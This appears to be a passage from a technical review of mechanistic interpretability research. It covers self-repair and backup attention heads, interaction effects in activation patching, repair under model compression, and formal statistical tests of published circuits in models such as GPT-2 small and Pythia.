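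Rushing and Nanda identified normalisation as one cause of self-repair. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the ablation raises the scale by 2 percent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than the 0.5 the head supplied. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. The effect occurs even in a final layer with no components after it. Normalisation only enlarges what other components have already written and cannot supply a missing name, so this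 sort of repair is mostly an artefact of ablation.

Individual MLP neurons also contribute to erasure. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron alone offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons that respond vary with the prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of tokens.

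It is odd that training would produce a defence against damage that never occurs in use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads in different layers can do the same job, and that whichever acts earliest leaves less for the others to do. In support of this, the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and on indirect-object sentences they start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, heads that continue a repeated pattern did not seem to have backups, though that evidence was anecdotal. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied a related but distinct problem, recovery from corrupted prompts, and found that recovery in a small arithmetic model largely survived ablating the heads of any one layer.

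### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

A dormant backup is hard to find in an intact model. In the toy network, ablating B has no effect, and the same is true of ablating a component C that isn't in the formula. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score built from those measurements can separate them.

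Their method asks the researcher to name a set of primary components, remove it, and see how much more each remaining component matters:

score(B) = effect of removing B with M gone − effect of removing B with M present

In the toy network, B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and C scores 0. The subtraction discounts components that matter equally in both conditions. In a real model, the effect is the squared change in the next-token logits, weighted by each token's original probability, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

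Gong and colleagues removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking of heads | AUC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.67 |
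| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |

A control tested whether any serious damage would reveal the same heads. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. Removing those sets gave an average AUC of 0.40. Freezing the normalisation raised the original score to 0.98, so normalisation isn't producing that score.

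The 0.94 still somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct influence after this same knockout, which favors any score that repeats it. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the answer does even better, at 0.97, and ranking them by which heads tend to be active together reaches 0.93. The labels are also imperfect, since other measurements suggest that some of the eight do not compensate.

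A freezing experiment is more convincing evidence that other heads' responses help maintain the answer, because it doesn't use the labels. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues also held their eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

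Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests on other groups of heads, the score agreed in direction with measured repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated patterns improved it more than adding random heads did. The selected heads improved it more than the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

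For complete mediation, the theorem matters more than the ranking. A researcher might try to show that M is a complete mediator by ablating every other component in turn and finding no effect. The toy network gives that result even though M is not a complete mediator. A test of complete mediation has to hold M fixed while something else varies.

### Do backups switch on, or were they pushing back all along?

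The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small added 0.57 to the logit difference before Gong and colleagues removed anything and 1.68 afterwards, so they were already contributing before any failure, despite the name "backup". Ablation can't show how their contribution changes between those two points. In the toy network with B on, the backup term is 1 − M, a straight line. A different network might have a switch that stays off until M drops below 0.2 and then supplies the full 1. Both give 0 at M = 1 and 1 at M = 0, but at M = 0.5 the line gives 0.5 and the switch gives 0.

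Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real compensators follow the line. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to a series of doses λ:

activation = m + λ(a − m)

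Here a is the core's normal activation on the statement and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements in the pair. A dose of 1 leaves the core's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives the core its activation from the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles it. Replacing its activation with a dataset average of 5 gives doses of 0.5 and −0.5. In GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation of one name mover fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 percent of sentence pairs,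 compared with 8 percent for another.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict. These parts were neurons and similar fixed directions in the weights. To measure a direction's contribution, they swapped its activation for the one it had on the opposite statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. Their law is

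contribution = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants for each direction. A negative γ makes the direction a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A positive γ makes it a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses in an audited sample.

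The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. As the researchers acknowledge, the test doses lie between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't prove that it is straight. Beyond −1 the response flattens out. The smoothness is still evidence against an abrupt switch. However, the study covered only one task and one answer token. The 52 to 16 split is also weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

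Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object circuit, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The strongest backup head had a slope of −0.13, and two heads labelled as backups had slopes indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the clean model.

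They are probably right that nothing has to switch on. But a head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. For example, a head with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.1 at full dose, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.3 under reversal, so its support grows as the core fails. The 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured suggests that the backup heads, taken together, behave this way. For such a head, "counterweight" and "backup" are two descriptions of the same linear response.

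The core is not a complete mediator. The law fits well only if the term *own* can differ between true and false statements, and that difference is information about the verdict that reaches the direction without passing through the core. When Ahmad and colleagues left the difference out, the law predicted Mistral's held-out results worse than a simple average would have. Swapping the core to the opposite statement's value also had a smaller effect than a complete mediator would have. It removed 53 to 57 percent of the margin for the right verdict, whereas swapping a complete mediator would have reversed the margin, a change of 200 percent. By this measure, the core carries only 26 to 28 percent of the total effect.

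### Repair under compression

Nobody ablates heads in a model that is serving users, but companies do compress models, by rounding their weights or deleting parts of them. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how well the rest of the network absorbs this kind of damage. They used the indirect-object task and a group of retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its logit, as name movers do. Their accounting is exact apart from small numerical residuals:

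harm to the output = lost direct contribution − release − backup response − normalisation

Zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 was release, the weakening of copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. Another 0.51 was the backup response, the net change in every other head and MLP.

Only part of this repair needs another route from the names to the answer. Copy-suppression heads respond to the name that the retrieval heads write, so they erase less when the retrieval heads are removed. The backup response is more likely to involve another route, although it also includes any MLPs that have stopped erasing.

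Compensation for a removed component varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared how six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, responded when a removal took away 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output still fell by 0.38 logits. Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads. Before any removal, these heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model has more suppression to release.

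The researchers then repeated the damage at about 0.8 logits while holding the responding heads at their clean outputs. The table gives the harm to the output in logits. A negative number means the model did better than before the damage.

| Pythia model | Lost contribution | Harm, free to respond | Harm, backups held | Harm, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
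| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12B model, the attention heads' responses added up to 0.07 logits, but preventing the selected backups from responding caused a loss of 0.30 logits. Individual adjustments can therefore matter even when the net response is small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel out, since the backup response involved 34 heads in the 12B model and one in the 1B model, but they haven't tested this.

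Because repair is weaker in large models, ablating a head in one gives a result closer to the head's direct contribution. Weaker repair doesn't make any particular head a more complete mediator, though. By the researchers' criterion, the 12B model has 389 retrieval heads, compared with 98 in the 410M model. A loss of 0.5 logits leaves most of the 12B model's original 4.3-logit preference for the right name.

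Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits gave a similar trend. The unrepaired share of the lost contribution rose from 55 percent at 410M parameters to 91 percent at 12B, though not steadily. When half of all heads were deleted at random, repair showed no consistent trend with size, and it declined with size only when the researchers chose deletions that hit the retrieval heads unusually hard. Gupta and colleagues simulated the compression and spared the copy-suppression heads, so a deployed model might repair less.

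### A task with no compact backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backup components and didn't find any. Their task tests animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. The score is the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the sentence pairs it handled correctly, slightly under half of the total.

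For each model, they ranked the connections between components and took as the circuit the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between the two sentences. The circuit contained 1.7 percent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in the other models. They then deleted the circuit and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best one restored less than 0.05 percent of the difference. Even when they deleted only the 20 top-ranked connections, the best replacement restored at most 5.6 percent.

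Knocking out all three name movers left 95 percent of the logit difference, but corrupting these 20 connections left between 1 and 6 percent of the animacy effect. On these sentences, the 20 connections come close to passing the noising test for complete mediation. No other set of 20 that the researchers tried reduced the effect by a similar amount.

Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could have missed redundancy spread thinly over many connections. Which connections they removed may matter more. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-scoring in their circuits, and much of the model's information about the verb seems to pass through it. Any later backup would need that information too, so deleting this connection would disable both the original mechanism and its backup. Wang and colleagues found their backups by removing only the last step of a circuit.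 The equivalent test for animacy would remove only the late MLPs that write the preference into the logits, then search again.

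## How much of a component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network?

Backup heads are one reason the effect of removing a head depends on what the other heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this dependence can affect any activation-patching result, and that a researcher can measure it with one more patched run of the model. In GPT-2 small, the dependence cancels almost nine tenths of the strongest name mover head's effect.

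### Four runs of the model

Let a be the clean sentence and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the activations that a component M has on them. A researcher can then run the model in four ways:

| Logit difference | Sentence the model reads | Activation at M |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Its own |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Copied from the corrupted run |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Copied from the clean run |
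| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Its own |

Most patching papers report the loss from noising, which is the difference between the two clean-sentence runs:

measured effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The gain from denoising is the difference between the two corrupted-sentence runs:

pure effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The bypass stays at its clean value in noising and at its corrupted value in denoising. The gap between the results is the interaction effect, the part of the measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network:

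interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The measured effect is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction.

Two toy networks show how far apart the measures can be. The first is the network with a backup from the discussion of self-repair, and the second needs both of its components. In each network, M and B are 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | Measured | Pure | Interaction |
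|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M + (1 − M)B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising misses M when another component can compensate for it, and denoising misses M when it affects the output only in combination with another component, so switching methods only changes which components a researcher overlooks. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how this affects an automated search that denoises components one at a time. In a network whose output is M × B, restoring the first input doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the other input then does change the output, so the search keeps only the input it tested second.

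If M is a complete mediator, noising and denoising each reproduce the total effect, so the interaction is zero. A nonzero interaction therefore rules out complete mediation for that pair of sentences, but finding no interaction doesn't establish it, since a component that does nothing also has an interaction of zero.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising result the natural indirect effect and the denoising result the pure indirect effect. Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), leaves the treatment at a reference value and gives the mediator the value it would have under treatment. If the corrupted sentence is the reference, this definition describes the denoising result instead.

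Robins and Greenland used the word "pure" for direct effects in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records that Pearl adopted their definition and changed the name to "natural". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses both words, and its "pure natural indirect effect" corresponds to denoising and its "total natural indirect effect" to noising.

All this can reverse if a researcher treats the clean sentence as the reference. Pearl's formula then becomes Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a), which is the noising result with its sign flipped. A reader comparing two papers has to check which sentence the researchers gave the model and which activation they copied, because the name alone doesn't specify them.

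The same ambiguity arises when splitting a total effect into shares. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the four-run notation, the total effect is the pure effect through M, plus the pure effect through the bypass, plus the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and can attack the disease only when that protein is active. Neither works without the other, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit comes from the interaction.

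### The strongest name mover

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed all four runs for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences. Each corrupted sentence used the same template as its clean partner but had three new, unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for five heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the induction head helps detect the repetition.

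| Head | Role | Pure | Interaction | Measured | Rank by pure effect | Rank by measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

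Copying L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Removing that output from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. Removing the name mover L9H6 from the clean run even improves the answer, so a researcher who relied on noising would classify it as harmful. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, used a different method on the same circuit and also found that L9H6 can make the prediction worse, depending on which other heads are active.

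By contrast, L8H6 has the largest measured effect of any head, but restoring it in a corrupted run does not improve the answer. When the corrupted sentence is about Alice, Bob and Carol, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, so steering them away from another name does not help.

Ranking heads by either measured effect or pure effect leaves out part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by measured effect, but only one of them, L5H5, does so by pure effect. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank higher by pure effect (between 4th and 12th) than by measured effect (between 15th and 128th).

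These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the pure effect's standard deviation across sentence pairs is larger than its mean. L9H9 is one of the four exceptions, so its large pure effect is fairly consistent.

### Why similar sentences give small interactions

The size of the interaction depends partly on how different the two sentences are inside the network. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between them, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. M and its bypass add their vectors together in the residual stream, so the four runs put the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the logit difference. The pure effect is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the measured effect is the change along the opposite side. If Ψ is a flat slope over this region,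 the two changes are equal and there is no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that curvature limits the difference:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The double bars denote a vector's length, and the curvature is the largest second derivative in any direction.

Interaction makes up a smaller share of the measured effect when the clean and corrupted sentences produce closer values, as a simple case shows. Suppose Ψ = m + mb, where m is the component's output, b is the bypass, and both are 0 on the corrupted sentence. If both are 1 on the clean sentence, the pure effect and the interaction are each 1, so interaction is half of the measured effect. If both are only 0.1 on the clean sentence, the pure effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.01, about 9 percent of the measured effect. The share falls because the pure effect is proportional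 to the change in m, while the interaction is proportional to the product of the changes in m and b.

How closely the two measures agree varies widely across tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the components in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the model must match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The lowest correlations were 0.15 and 0.10, so in those cases the choice between noising and denoising almost entirely determined which components looked important.

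Interaction was mostly zero in another group of models, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Researchers use compiled models to test interpretability methods because they know in advance what each component does. Tracr stores different variables in separate parts of the residual stream, which probably helps keep their effects additive. A method that ignores interaction could therefore recover a compiled model's circuit perfectly and still misrank the heads of GPT-2.

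Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues also found nearly additive effects in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the best-known early use of mediation analysis on language models. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and their score was the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". They changed "she" to "he" and copied each head's attention weights from one version of the prompt to the other. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they found surprising in such a non-linear model.

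That sum assumes no interaction, an assumption Vig and colleagues stated and checked. For every example, they plotted each head's effect under one pronoun against its effect under the other. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, and it explained 78 percent of the variance. The heads' separate effects also added up to within about 11 percent of the effect of changing all heads at once. The prompts differed in a single pronoun, and in GPT-2 small changing it moved the score by only about 25 percent on average. The curvature bound suggests that the effects added up because the runs stayed in a small region where the network is nearly linear.

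In one case from the same paper, the effects were far from additive. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the probability of "he" relative to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, a factor of 94. In GPT-2 small, patching all neurons at once gave an average effect of 112.3 on such prompts, but the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically. Some of this gap may arise because the score is a ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.575, together they would multiply it by 94, although each one's effect on the logit difference would be the same whatever the others did. Whether components interact therefore depends partly on the scale a researcher chooses.

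Using similar sentences reduces interaction but can hide some components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the corrupted indirect-object sentences by swapping tokens for similar ones, instead of using three unrelated names, the interaction fell sharply and the two rankings nearly matched. But all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had ranked second. These heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, so an experiment designed to eliminate interaction can't detect them.

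### Removing heads in groups

Another way to deal with interactions inside a circuit is to treat the whole circuit as one mediator and patch it all at once. This moves the problem to the boundary between the circuit and everything else. For two groups of components A and B, the cross-interaction is

effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

This quantity is positive when removing either group makes the other matter more, as when one backs up the other, and negative when removing either makes the other matter less. Its sign is therefore opposite to that of the four-run interaction, which is negative for a component with a backup.

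In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the corrupted sentence lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads lowered it less than replacing the circuit heads alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed connections instead of heads.

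The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the discrepancy. Removing them from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they help on ordinary sentences. Removing them after the circuit was gone raised it by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction is the difference between these two contributions, −2.52, and the totals agree apart from rounding: 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67. Testing the outside heads in only one of these conditions would give the wrong sign for their contribution in the other.

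Cross-interactions can also be positive and large. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and eight backup heads together, which reduced the logit difference by 1.30, while the eleven separate effects summed to 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found redundancy in a different circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the MLP in layer 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517, but removing both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. The original study of this circuit did not test removing components in combination.

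*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a much more extreme pair in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. Removing one row of weights in an MLP layer raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and removing another row in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, more than 70 times the sum of the separate increases. The researchers then perturbed rows in many combinations and tried to predict the results. A statistical model that gave each row a fixed contribution explained 52 percent of the variance in new combinations, and adding terms for pairs of rows raised this to 89 percent.

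*Perturbation Probing* (2026) offers contrary evidence from 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, measured over 16 prompts. The summed interactions correlated only weakly with an additive ranking's error on each prompt (0.20 and 0.18), which suggests that the interactions are mostly noise and that adding up single-neuron scores is a fair approximation. This gives some support to rankings of strong neurons, but the pairs came only from the 20 or 30 neurons with the highest individual scores. The test would therefore have missed a pair like the one in DNABERT-2, whose members look unimportant by themselves.

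### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend trying to eliminate interaction. They follow an argument from epidemiology. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that interaction often corresponds to something real, such as whether damage heals once its cause stops, which a doctor would want to know. Acid reflux, for example, inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and in this simplified picture the whole effect is interaction. Radiation damage to the gonads is permanent and causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is pure.

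A large interaction indicates that a head's importance depends on the chosen sentences, and that a search that ranks heads one at a time will probably miss something. The sign of the interaction gives some idea of what the search would miss. In the indirect-object circuit, name movers and the backup heads that resemble them mostly have negative interactions and positive pure effects. Heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions and pure effects near zero. The two negative name movers also have positive interactions, but their pure effects are strongly negative.

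The score works well as a warning but is less reliable as an explanation, because it doesn't identify what a head interacts with. Removing the name movers changed the effects of three of the four backups that resemble them by less than 0.02, even though all four have negative interactions and so would be expected to matter more once the name movers are gone. The clearest increases were in other backups. L10H2's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction was only −0.07, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

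Positive interactions are just as ambiguous, because both the repetition detectors and the negative name movers have them. Removing an S-inhibition head makes every repetition detector less useful, as in a sequence where each component depends on the next, but it makes the negative name movers less harmful. Without L8H6, the harm from L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. Telling these relationships apart requires a test that removes both heads.

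Testing for interactions soon takes too much computation. Measuring how each head in GPT-2 small interacts with the rest of the network takes 288 patched runs for each pair of sentences, twice as many as noising alone. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads is still feasible in a small model. But the exact formula for a group's effect has a term for every subset of the group, which means about 67 million terms for the 26-head circuit and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads.

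Pairwise scores can miss interactions among three or more components. Aghilar and colleagues describe a network with three inputs, each randomly on or off, whose output is on when an odd number of inputs are on. Any two inputs reveal nothing about the output, so pairwise scores are zero or misleading, even though the three inputs together determine it. They propose measuring what a component adds to every set of the others. Its smallest gain counts as its unique contribution, any further gain it makes when acting alone counts as redundancy, and any gain beyond that when combined with others counts as synergy. By this measure, M is entirely redundant in the toy network with a backup and entirely synergistic in M × B. The method separated redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs in the indirect-object circuit, but an exhaustive count was practical for only ten heads, which have 1,024 subsets.

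Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their scores because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by removing groups of them by hand. Few circuits have been studied this way. In a model whose functions are spread more widely across its components, each interaction score would mix several relationships, and there would be no independent account to check it against.

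## How many published circuits pass formal tests?

In 2024, Shi and colleagues applied three statistical tests to six published circuits, which gives the closest thing to a pass rate. Two of the circuits had been written into a network by a compiler, and both passed all three tests. The other four, which researchers had found in trained models, passed 3 of 12 tests between them. Later studies have mostly tested one property at a time on newer models instead of repeating all three tests.

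### Three tests of an ideal circuit

An ideal circuit would do the task as well as the full model, be necessary for the model to do the task, and contain no unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues turned each requirement into a test. The null hypothesis, which each test assumes until the data contradict it, is that the circuit meets the requirement, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it.

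The equivalence test runs the circuit alone and the full model on the same examples, and counts how often the circuit scores higher. For an ideal circuit the differences would be chance, and each would win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit scores higher than model) − ½| < 0.1

so any win rate between 40 and 60 percent is acceptable. The size of the differences doesn't matter. A circuit that fell 0.01 logits short of the model on every sentence would fail, while one that was far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the other half would pass.

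For the independence test, the experimenters knock out the circuit and score what remains, called the complement. The null hypothesis is that the complement's score is statistically independent of the full model's score across examples. They measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle one set many times to estimate how much dependence would appear by chance.

This is the test closest to complete mediation. If all the information about the names reaches the answer through the circuit, the complement should contain no information about who gets the apple. But the test doesn't match complete mediation exactly. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in any sentence. That raises both scores whenever "Mary" is the right answer, so the scores could be dependent even if nothing about the sentence bypassed the circuit. And a complement that always scored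 the right name exactly one logit above the wrong one would pass, because a constant is independent of everything.

The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need. For each connection e, let δ(e) be the average change in the circuit's score when the experimenters remove it. They also add random paths to the circuit, on the assumption that these are useless, and measure the change from removing one of the added connections, r. The null hypothesis for each e is

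P(δ(e) > δ(r)) > 0.9

If the data reject this for any connection, the circuit fails.

### Three passes out of twelve

One of the two circuits compiled with Tracr reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after the second "Durs" in a text about the Dursleys. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year. The table gives the win rate for the equivalence test and the p-value for the independence test. A circuit fails the independence test if its p-value is below 0.05.

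| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Compiled | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Proportion | Compiled | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, no MLPs | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, no MLPs | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

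In the original table's caption, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, but in the text a circuit passes when the null is retained, and only that reading fits the p-values. The main text also lists the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, while the appendix lists it as failing because fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. If it is counted as a failure, the discovered circuits passed 2 of 12 tests.

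The compiled circuits' perfect record is partly assumed. Their outputs are identical to the full model's by design, so Shi and colleagues could not run the equivalence test on them and counted them as equivalent.

The induction circuit's pass on independence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test can fail to reject the null hypothesis either when the circuit is good or when there are too few data to detect a defect. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real defects. However, they describe the idealised tests as stringent, which would make a pass stronger evidence. The six circuits were familiar benchmarks, not a random sample, so 3 of 12 is not an estimate for the literature as a whole.

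The independence column is the most relevant to complete mediation, and one in four discovered circuits passed that test. Failing the minimality test isn't evidence against complete mediation, because adding connections to a complete mediator can't make it less complete.

Shi and colleagues deleted connections from the greater-than circuit, starting with the least important, and could remove about half without making it less faithful. They could remove about 20 percent from the indirect-object circuit. Benchmarks for automated circuit search had used these two circuits as the correct answers, so a search that omitted the unneeded connections would have scored lower.

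Testing connections one at a time can't settle whether a circuit is as small as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a weak kind of minimality, in which removing at least one component breaks the circuit, from a stronger kind, in which removing any component breaks it. Even a circuit that meets the stronger standard may contain unnecessary connections. If one connection adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing either does damage but removing both does none. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) avoids this problem by training models further until a behaviour runs through a much smaller circuit, sometimes only three connections, so that researchers can test every subset. The smaller circuit is easier to verify, but it belongs to the further-trained model rather than the original.

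### Better than random, but not specific to the task

Shi and colleagues also ran less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones, and all four discovered circuits did well. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out an equal number of random connections from the rest of the model. When the random connections could also come from the circuit itself, this held for every circuit except docstring.

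The damage from a knockout is by itself a poor measure of a circuit's quality, because corrupting all of GPT-2 small did less damage than corrupting either of its two circuits alone.

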